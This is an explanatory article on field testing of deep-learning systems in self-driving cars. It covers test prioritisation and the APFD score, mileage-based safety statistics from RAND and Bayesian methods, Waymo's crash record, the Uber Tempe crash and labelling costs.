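# Field testing of safety-critical deep learning systems: why it is laborious and how test prioritisation helps

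## What is field testing, and what does it mean to prioritise tests?

Field testing means testing a system in the conditions where people use it or will use it, or on data recorded there. For a self-driving car, those conditions are public roads, with their weather, roadworks and other drivers. The car's software contains deep neural networks (DNNs), programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Engineers cannot find out what a DNN will do at a wet junction at dusk by reading its code, so they have to test it, and there are far more situations to test than they have time to check. Test prioritisation means ordering the tests so that the most useful come first and the team can stop when its budget runs out.

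In slides from 2019, the chip maker NVIDIA described its recording fleet of thirty test cars, each with twelve cameras as well as radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). If every camera takes 30 frames a second, which is an assumed but ordinary rate, one car records about ten million images in eight hours on the road. Ten people spending half a minute on each image would check 9,600 in an eight-hour shift, or just under one in a thousand, while the car could record another ten million. In its blog post *What Is Active Learning?*, NVIDIA estimates that a fleet of a hundred such cars would need more than a million people to go through the images. NVIDIA sells computers for this work and has no reason to understate the number, but assuming half a minute per image gives nearly the same figure.

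Most of those images show nothing of interest. A few show the software getting something wrong. Which 9,600 should the ten people open?

### What there is to check

A DNN consists of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. The pixel values of an image enter the first layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result, and the last layer produces one raw score for each possible class. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the average error over the training examples is small.

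Many networks end with a function called softmax, which turns the raw scores into probabilities. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) bases one of its ranking methods on softmax. The function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "post" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest value, here "pedestrian". The 0.67 is not a measured chance of being right, and a network can give a very high value to a wrong answer.

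Networks in cars usually produce more than a single class. The object detectors in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) produce a map of probabilities for each class, with one value for every patch of the image. Other networks output a steering angle. In all these cases, the tester's difficulty is working out what the output should have been.

For ordinary software, a specification defines the correct behaviour. An engineer can write down that a car must stop at a red light, but nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels are a red light. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on automated driving, Ali points out that the specification of a deep neural network (DNN) is only implicit in its training data and in the error measure that training minimises, and both may leave out rare situations that matter for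 safety. Byun and colleagues add that if a program could compute the right answer automatically, the DNN would be unnecessary.

A computer can run some partial checks without knowing the correct output. For example, adding light rain to an image should not drastically change the steering command, and a computer can test whether it does. Ali describes several checks of this kind. But a network that misses a pedestrian both with and without the rain would pass. Detecting that error requires a label, meaning the correct output for that input, and a person has to take the time to supply it.

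It is important to know whether a test can reveal prediction errors or driving failures. A prediction error is a wrong output on one input, and a driving failure is unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane or hitting something. Many prediction errors cause no driving failure. For example, the network may miss a pedestrian in one frame but detect her in the next, and the car brakes as it should. A car can also perceive everything correctly and still plan a bad manoeuvre.

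### From recordings to driverless cars

*A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, by Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, sorts 80 studies from 1989 to 2017 by where a test runs and which copy of the software it runs on. The categories come from general software engineering, and the running example is an online shop, but the categories fit cars quite well.

Ex-vivo testing, in their vocabulary, brings data from the field into the laboratory. For cars, this means replay, in which engineers run new software on recordings of earlier drives and compare its outputs with labels. Replay puts nobody at risk, and engineers can repeat it as often as they like. It exposes prediction errors well but is poor at exposing driving failures, because a recording does not react to the software. If the new software would have braked two seconds earlier, for example, the recording continues as if it had not.

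Offline testing happens in the field but on a separate copy of the software. For example, the old version can drive a car while a new version receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done, with no connection to the steering or brakes.

Online testing uses the actual system in service. One example is a road test with a safety driver, in which the software drives while a trained person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A timely takeover prevents the failure that analysts wanted to observe, so they must work out afterwards whether the car would have coped without it. Driverless operation has no safety driver and takes place inside an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as certain districts of one city. Waymo has offered driverless rides on this basis since 2020, and each ride also provides an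 observation of the system.

Bertolino and colleagues remark that some companies increasingly practise online testing, "of course when the SUT [system under test] has no safety-critical aspects". Their example is Netflix, which tests the robustness of its cloud services while customers use them. A car on a public road is safety-critical, so developers use a safety driver and put effort into all the work that comes before road testing.

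The term "field testing" has a narrower and a wider sense. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) uses it only for tests that run in the production environment and calls the wider category "field-based" testing. The wider sense is more convenient for driving, because a day on the road and the replay of that day's recordings are parts of the same testing effort.

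The main stages of testing before the road are simulation and the closed test track. Both use scenarios, which are descriptions of driving situations that include the road, the weather and other road users. On a track, engineers stage scenarios with real vehicles, so the tyres and rain are real, but they can stage only a few a day. A simulator can run thousands, including those too dangerous to stage. Simulation still takes time. Ali worked with a collection of 32,580 road scenarios that needs more than 1,000 hours of simulated driving for a single pass, or about two minutes per scenario. A team that changes its software every week would have to repeat that pass every week.

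Results from the same collection are a reason to test beyond simulation. Its creators reported that 61% of the scenarios passed when the built-in controller of the BeamNG.tech simulator drove. Ali converted the roads for Udacity's simulator and had them driven by DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, and 98% passed. Ali attributes the difference mainly to the driving software, but the simulator also changed, so the comparison cannot reliably separate the two causes. Either way, a pass applies only to one combination of road, simulator and driving software, and testers still have to check whether it holds on a real road.

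According to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, field testing is preferable where the environment is uncertain, because a model of such an environment is full of errors and can produce false results. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, says that field tests consume many resources and require a fully built system, but provide insights that neither laboratory tests nor simulation can.

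### Finding failures and counting them

People test for two quite different reasons, and much confusion about prioritisation comes from running them together.

One reason to test a system is to find failures and fix them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, call this debug testing. A tester with this aim wants to find as many failures as possible for the effort and does not care whether the tests resemble ordinary use.

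The other reason to test is to estimate how often the system fails in use. This is called operational testing, and its tests have to represent real use. The simplest method is to draw inputs at random from the field, score each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and take the average. That average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in the field, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of labelled inputs.

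Estimating a network's error rate and finding errors to repair call for different samples. In an invented example, a car has recorded 10,000 images, and the network is wrong on 100 of them, or 1%. A random sample of 200 images will contain about two errors, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate but few errors to use in repairing the network. A good ordering might place 60 errors among the first 200 images, which is much more useful for repair. But estimating the error rate from those 200 images would give 30%, which is thirty times too high.

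Li, Cao and colleagues go further and doubt that individual errors of a DNN deserve much attention. Developers expect a trained network to be wrong on a small share of inputs, and a single error hardly helps them debug it, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. This argument is persuasive for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but less so for a car. If a car's network repeatedly misses pedestrians in the rain, developers need to act, whatever its average accuracy. They can add such images to the training data, which Byun and colleagues test in their experiments.

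The research is split in the same way. Bertolino and colleagues left operational testing based on usage profiles out of their survey because its literature had developed separately from work on field testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* distinguishes exploratory field tests, which look for unexpected behaviour and corner cases, from endurance tests, which examine how a robot holds up under sustained load. Endurance testing, though not quite statistical estimation, also needs long periods of ordinary operation, whereas exploratory testing benefits from going straight to unusual cases.

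### Ordering and selecting

Prioritising a set of tests means choosing the order in which to run them. A value function f assigns a number to each possible order, and the task is to find an order s* for which f(s*) is at least as large as f(s) for every other order s. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this definition for DNN inputs, following an older one for conventional software.

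Applying the definition literally is impractical, because it would mean comparing every possible order, and ten tests already have 3,628,800. The value of an order also depends on which tests fail, which testers don't know until they check them. Practical methods therefore score each test using information available beforehand, such as how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, and sort the tests by that score. How good the resulting order is depends on how well the score predicts failure.

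Sorting by individual scores also ignores how similar the tests are to each other, a problem Haussmann and colleagues ran into with road images. Consecutive video frames look almost alike and receive almost the same score, so a single scene can fill the top of the list. The value function scores the whole order, so it could in principle penalise such repetition.

Test selection, unlike prioritisation, chooses a subset of the tests and discards the rest. Ali explains the difference using regression testing, in which engineers test again after a change to check whether it broke anything. They can remove redundant tests permanently, pick a subset that suits the latest change, or keep every test and change only the order. Permanent removal carries the greatest risk. Ali cites studies of conventional software in which reduced test suites missed up to half of the regression faults after large code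 changes.

In the depot, prioritisation and selection differ less than they seem to. If the shift ends after 9,600 images, the remaining ten million go unexamined under either approach. But with an ordering, the team does not have to fix its budget in advance. If two more people arrive in the afternoon, they can continue from image 9,601. The team can also turn an ordering into a selection at any point by taking the images at the top of the list.

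Test prioritisation can order three kinds of thing. One is recorded inputs waiting for labels, as in the depot. The same problem arises with training data. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) notes that driving data arrives faster than people can annotate it, and Haussmann and colleagues chose images for labelling from a pool of two million taken by cars on the road, many of them irrelevant. Both works concern active learning, in which the network's outputs help decide which examples people should label for its further training. Byun and colleagues borrow techniques from active learning, but they distinguish its search for data that will improve the network from test prioritisation's search for inputs on which the network fails. These are often the same inputs, but they need not be.

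Testers can also prioritise scenarios. The scarce resource is then simulator or track time, and judging the outcome is often easier than labelling an image, because a simulator records the positions of the car and the lane and can report a lane departure automatically.

The remaining candidate for prioritisation is the moment when a fleet records. Cars cannot keep all their sensor data, so onboard software needs a rule for what to save. Bertolino and colleagues call an event that starts a field test a trigger, and events such as hard braking or a takeover by the safety driver could trigger recording in the same way. A car has to keep or drop each moment without knowing what will happen later that day, so this is not strictly ordering. In practice, the rule is a threshold that engineers raise when storage runs short.

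### A score for orderings

To compare two orderings, researchers need a particular value function, and the usual choice is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. For n tests of which m fail,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n).

Early failures have low position numbers, so they subtract little from the score. If two of ten tests fail and the ordering places them at positions 1 and 3, the positions sum to 4, and APFD = 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they are at positions 6 and 9, the sum is 15, and APFD = 1 − 15/20 + 1/20 = 0.30. A random order scores 0.50 on average, which is the baseline for judging any method.

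Although the scale runs from 0 to 1, the best possible ordering in this example, with failures at positions 1 and 2, scores only 0.90. With m failures among n inputs, the maximum is 1 − m/(2n), so it drops as failures become more common. This affects how published results should be read. One of the image networks that Li, Chen and colleagues test is right on 80.30% of its inputs, so its maximum is about 0.90. One of their text networks is right on 99.03%, so its maximum is above 0.99. A score of 0.88 is therefore close to the maximum for the image network but well below it for the text network.

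APFD also treats every wrong output as one fault of equal weight. A hundred consecutive frames in which the network misses the same pedestrian count as a hundred faults, and a misread parking sign weighs as much as any one of those frames. Computing the score requires knowing where all the failures are, which takes a label for every input, so researchers calculate it on fully labelled datasets. The ten people in the depot have no such dataset, but they can see how many of the last few hundred images they opened the network got wrong, and whether that number is falling.

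## How many miles must be driven to show that a vehicle is safe?

A random sample of a few hundred images will usually contain some of a network's errors, but road deaths are much rarer. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, where people drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet could therefore drive for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average human driver.

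In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a vehicle must be driven to show that it is safe. People who argue that road testing alone cannot prove a car safe still usually start from their numbers.

### Miles without a death

The simplest calculation assumes that a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of completing a single mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the probability of completing n miles safely is Rⁿ. If the car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, Rⁿ is the chance that it gets through the whole test by luck. A tester who wants 95% confidence has to drive until that chance has dropped to 5%. Writing C for the confidence,

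C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For the US death rate, F is 0.0000000109. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and for such a small F the logarithm of R is very nearly −F. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. At 95% confidence, the required failure-free distance is therefore about three divided by the failure rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

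The 95% means that a car whose rate was equal to or worse than the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. It is not the probability that the car is safe.

Kalra and Paddock also give the formula for tests with failures. One death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million.

### Measuring the rate, and beating the human one

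A run without deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate itself takes far more driving, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed. For x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √x on either side, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the hundred cars. An estimate this precise could come only from cars already in service, because nobody would run a test that required 96 deaths.

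Kalra and Paddock then consider a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. How far must it drive to show this? With H for the human rate and λ for the car's rate, their formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 sets the power, which is the chance that the test detects a real improvement, at 80%. The required distance is 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

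Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need much less driving:

| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
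| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock remark that vehicles become harder to assess as they get better, because failures become so rare. That is true for estimating the rate, but a car that is much safer than a human driver is easier to tell apart from one. In the formula, the gap between the two rates is squared and sits in the denominator. A car whose true death rate was 80% below the human one would have a better than four-in-five chance of proving itself safer within about 580 million miles. (This uses an exact count, since their approximation is reliable only with thirty or more deaths.)

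They also call their results optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed. In fact, police records miss many injuries and crashes, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. As in all operational testing, the miles must also represent ordinary driving, so a team that seeks out difficult junctions must weight its results to correct for that choice.

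### Counting what is known before the road test

The RAND calculation does not account for anything a developer learned before road testing. It requires the same 275 million miles whether or not the car has a carefully verified emergency braking system.

Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then updates these probabilities, called the prior, with the test results. However, very few people could justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that part.

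*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the RAND example. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. For a test without deaths, the most pessimistic prior gives a 90% probability that the car is exactly a hundred times safer and a 10% probability that its fatality rate is just above the human rate. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of bad car to detect, because it can easily drive a long way without killing anyone.

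The rest is a matter of odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and needs 19 to 1, which is 95%. Every mile without a death improves the odds a little. If p is the human death rate and ε is the target, the odds after n such miles are 9 × e^(n(p − ε)), and so

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 = 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But an assessor who is 10% sure at the start needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when the assessor starts out just under 50% sure.

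The saving comes from the assumption, because an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human is also at least 90% sure that it is as safe as a human, and the 69 million miles only raise this to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a separate safety system, for example one that brings the car to a stop, if that system is simple enough to build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. They also mention simulation as a source. The better the tests before road driving are at exposing failures, the more a clean result should count. However, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) write in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the same work, that justifying a strong enough prior "remains an unsolved problem".

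With the same 90% prior, a single death raises the distance needed to show that the car is as safe as a human from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the pessimist can now suppose that a good car would have been practically perfect. The example allows death rates as low as one in a million billion miles, and a car that safe would almost certainly not have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. A less extreme lower limit would give a smaller number, but still one far above 69 million.

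### Do miles on earlier software count?

Both calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers retrain the networks and release new software, often because of what they saw on the road. If only miles driven on the current version count, the total goes back to zero with every release. This adds to the labour of repeating tests after each update.

Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts based on past trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. The reasoning behind these forecasts is that if every version so far has been better than the one before, the next one probably will be too. Their 2019 paper applies this reasoning to 51 months of Waymo's reports on disengagements, the moments when control passes from the software to the human driver. The better models put the median distance to the next disengagement at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles.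 However, the latest update might have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

Their 2020 paper bases the required mileage on how confident the assessor is that an updated version is no worse than the old one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it has to drive 170 million.

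The last number is surprisingly higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed when it started with no miles driven. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct grounds for believing the old version to be a hundred times safer than a human, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct grounds for believing the same of the new version could ignore the old miles and ask for 69 million again.

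Miles driven before an update therefore count for a lot when there is strong evidence that the update did not make the car less safe, and for very little otherwise. That evidence has to come mainly from testing the new version before it goes on the road. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, but it uses confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous instead of confidence in the update.

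### What the log has to record

Counting failures also assumes that the records describe them well enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when they don't. Their example is a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let the driving software continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm and braking unnecessarily, or by missing a real danger. A crude log might record when the monitor failed but not which kind of failure it was.

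The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after a single failure it can matter enormously. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many further correct decisions the monitor must make before a cautious assessor is 95% confident in it again. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has evidence that neither type can be arbitrarily rare, needs about 10 trillion more. An assessor working from the crude log would ask for about a thousandth as many.

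The problem is worse without evidence that both types of failure occur, because a pessimist could then suppose that a good monitor only ever raises false alarms. A missed danger in the log would then prove that the monitor is not good, and no number of correct decisions would restore confidence. The crude log hides this possibility, so it makes the monitor look more trustworthy than a complete log would.

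Recording the type of failure takes work, because analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, as they do after a safety driver takes over.

Salako and Muhammad count decisions and give no way to convert them into miles or crashes. Their results also apply only between major software updates. However, one of their further calculations, which drops the assumption that each decision is independent of the last, does bear on the RAND formula. In that calculation, a growing clean record raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it, because a long spell of easy conditions could explain the record just as well. The same doubt applies to miles driven on the same streets in the same weather.

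### Waymo's 271 million miles

A hundred cars was a generous assumption in 2016, when Google's whole test fleet had 55. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its total at the end of March was more than 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months. The hundred cars would need more than two years to drive that far.

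On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, three instead of 58. These counts include crashes that somebody else caused.

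In its publicity, Waymo presents the first difference as at least 841 people who avoided injury. This figure is estimated by subtracting the number of actual crashes from the number expected and assuming that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, is a useful outside check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the researchers examined 736 crash reports filed with the federal road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, while human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to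 the police.

The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, although IIHS notes that the sample there was relatively small. The overall figure is based on 64 driverless crashes, so by Kalra and Paddock's formula the crash rate is known to within about 25%. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a 68% reduction from none, though it falls slightly short of their 20% standard.

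*Rise of the machines* is not fully independent of Waymo. IIHS did its own analysis, but Waymo was the only company with published mileage, and the crash reports also come from the companies that operate the cars. The researchers had to read the written account of each crash and code what had happened, a method the study calls unsustainable as fleets and incidents grow.

### Which questions the mileage answers

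Waymo has now driven far enough to answer the harder RAND questions for injuries. About 180 injury crashes are enough to estimate the injury crash rate to within 15%. Waymo has also driven well over the 161 million miles needed to show a 20% improvement, and the measured improvement is four times as large. For crashes in general, the IIHS study supports the same conclusion with less data.

How much safer Waymo's vehicles look depends on the benchmark. Their rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 67 per 100 million, looks only slightly better than the 77 injuries in the RAND table, which counts injured people on all American roads, including quiet rural ones. The benchmark of 3.77 counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets and includes an allowance for unreported crashes.

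The benchmark also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Waymo explains that the 5.9 million crashes reported to US police in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a robotaxi collides with another car, the fleet's statistics include the crash but only the robotaxi's miles, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3. RAND's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles corresponds to the 1.9. The local benchmark is better for judging Waymo, but it does not indicate how the cars would do elsewhere.

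The mileage supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. At its recent pace, the fleet passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in fatal crashes. With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles, which it could reach in the spring of 2027, and each further death would raise the requirement. The 95% reduction does not establish a lower death rate either, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take more than forty years at 200 million miles a year, though less if the fleet keeps growing.

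By then, the software would have changed many times. Waymo approves each software release separately and describes its mileage as a check after the fact, so the results from the 271 million miles are an average over versions. They are good evidence that Waymo's approval process has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. How much driving can show about one version depends on the kind of failure. If the whole fleet ran the same software for a month, it would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, would have about 11. A month would be enough to confirm that a new version is still much better than human drivers at avoiding injuries, but far too short to compare death rates.

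The miles also come from a limited set of roads. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo is preparing driverless service in Denver, which gets a lot of snow, and plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore. It is also moving its software to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. After each of these changes, the earlier miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that there are other reasons to believe the change is harmless.

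Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that a developer could not drive enough miles to prove a car safe before offering it to the public. Waymo's record does not contradict this, because it drove most of its miles after release, while running a taxi service carrying passengers. Waymo had to base its decision to remove the safety driver on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and the replay of recordings.

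## What makes field testing so much work, apart from the miles?

A supervised test drive produces hours of recordings, and people then have to work out whether the software drove well. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, is the fullest public account of one such drive. It covers 39 minutes in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, which ended the drive. That software is long out of date, but other developers still have to prepare, record and analyse their drives in much the same way.

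Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, asked developers how they test these systems. They interviewed ten people from ten autonomous driving companies for up to an hour each, then grouped the answers into themes and used them to write a 33-question survey. They sent it to 1,978 developers and received 100 complete responses. Of the respondents, 54 worked at universities or research institutes, so the survey percentages are a rough guide to what happens inside companies.

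### Preparing the car and its crew

Uber's software could drive only on roads that Uber had already mapped. Staff first drove each route by hand while the sensors recorded its lane markings, kerbs, signs, traffic lights and slopes. The software later compared live sensor data with this map to locate the car. Uber had five such routes around Tempe, and the car that killed Herzberg was on an 11.2-mile loop through the city. Uber also kept its tests there below 45 mph, off highways, and out of heavy rain and snow.

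The crew and the car also need preparation. Uber's operator had completed three weeks of training, and she inspected the car inside and out before setting off. Technicians had recalibrated its sensors five days earlier.

One developer interviewed by Lou and colleagues said a complete road test took 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres and had to include highways, country roads and city streets. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, that is 1,250 to 2,500 hours of driving. With two people in the car, the company pays for 2,500 to 5,000 hours of work before anyone has looked at the data. Track tests cover far less distance but are also slow. Two interviewees said setting up and running the scenarios often took two weeks to a month.

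A company can halve the cost of its crews by putting one person in each car instead of two. Uber did this less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while its competitor Cruise, owned by General Motors, used two.

### The danger of the test itself

The operator's job was to watch the road and the software, with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and looked up again about one second before the impact.

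The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that nearly always works. They also said that Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators had contributed. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a safeguard. Fortune also reported that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

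Uber had also made the car unusually dependent on this one person. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent manoeuvre, and did not alert the operator when that second began.

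Better software makes the operator's job harder in one respect, because the rarer the failures, the longer she has to stay alert with nothing to do. Rare failures therefore increase the mileage and also wear down the person who is supposed to keep the test safe. Keeping operators alert costs money. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention in real time.

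### What California requires

The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process for examining a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads. California has long required permits and adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations require a company to first test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain as closely as practicable. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages and describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury.

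The application fee for a two-year permit is $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty test drivers, which is very little compared with the crews' wages. Each test driver must have held a licence for three years, have almost no traffic violations, and complete a training programme that includes defensive driving. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. When it applies, the company must tell the DMV which software version each car runs, and it may not charge passengers for rides in test vehicles.

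A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, on public roads throughout the operational design domain, before it can apply to test without one. For heavy trucks the requirement is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must then cover the same distance in driverless testing before it can apply to deploy commercially.

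These distances are far too short to establish a safety record, since even human drivers would average only 0.04 injuries in 50,000 miles. But they can expose frequent faults, and they give the company data for its safety case.

The new rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. A computer can pick out hard braking from the log, but someone has to find out why the car braked.

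### Storing the drive and finding the seconds that matter

Uber's car had eleven cameras for its driving software, as well as lidar and eight radars. In 39 minutes, the cameras together record about seven hours of video. The part that mattered most for the investigation lasted 5.6 seconds, from when the radar first detected Herzberg until the impact.

Storage is a substantial expense for a fleet that records all day. The ten million images that a twelve-camera car takes in an eight-hour shift fill about five terabytes if each is compressed to half a megabyte. Uploading them at one gigabit per second would take more than eleven hours, which is longer than the shift. One interviewee told Lou and colleagues that testers save the data locally or send it to the cloud, and that the company cleans and labels it afterwards. Preparing the data also involves aligning readings from sensors that measure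 at different rates, so that a camera image and a lidar scan show the same instant.

The crew can mark interesting moments while they drive. Uber's operator had a tablet for tagging unusual events on the road, odd software behaviour and equipment faults. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that she could record whether the situation had been hazardous. Tagging takes little effort, but it captures only what the operator notices. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress, so a network could mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle without any visible sign in the car. Somebody has to go through the recordings to find such errors.

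### Labelling

Labelling an image takes one decision if the labeller only has to name the main object. For an object detector, the labeller has to find every car, cyclist and pedestrian, draw a box around each, and give each box a class. For segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel, the labeller also has to trace the outlines. A bicycle takes much longer to trace than a lorry because the road shows through its wheels and frame.

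Outlining and checking a single image for Cityscapes, a public collection of street images that many developers use, took more than an hour and a half on average, according to a 2016 paper by its creators. One hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images, so labelling all of it to that standard would take 162,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, this would cost $1.6 million for one camera.

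Labelling with bounding boxes is much cheaper. If each image shows twenty objects and each box takes ten seconds to draw, the same hour of video takes 6,000 hours to label and costs $60,000.

Since neighbouring frames are alike, a team could outline one frame per second, which reduces the 162,000 hours to 5,400 but can miss rapid changes. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, Uber's software switched several times between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle and as an unknown object. A sample of one frame per second would have included only one or two frames from that interval and missed most of the switching.

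Software can suggest labels for people to correct, but Lou and colleagues found that this still leaves a lot of manual work. Several of the companies they interviewed passed this work to labelling firms or crowdsourcing sites, where many people each do a small part for a small payment.

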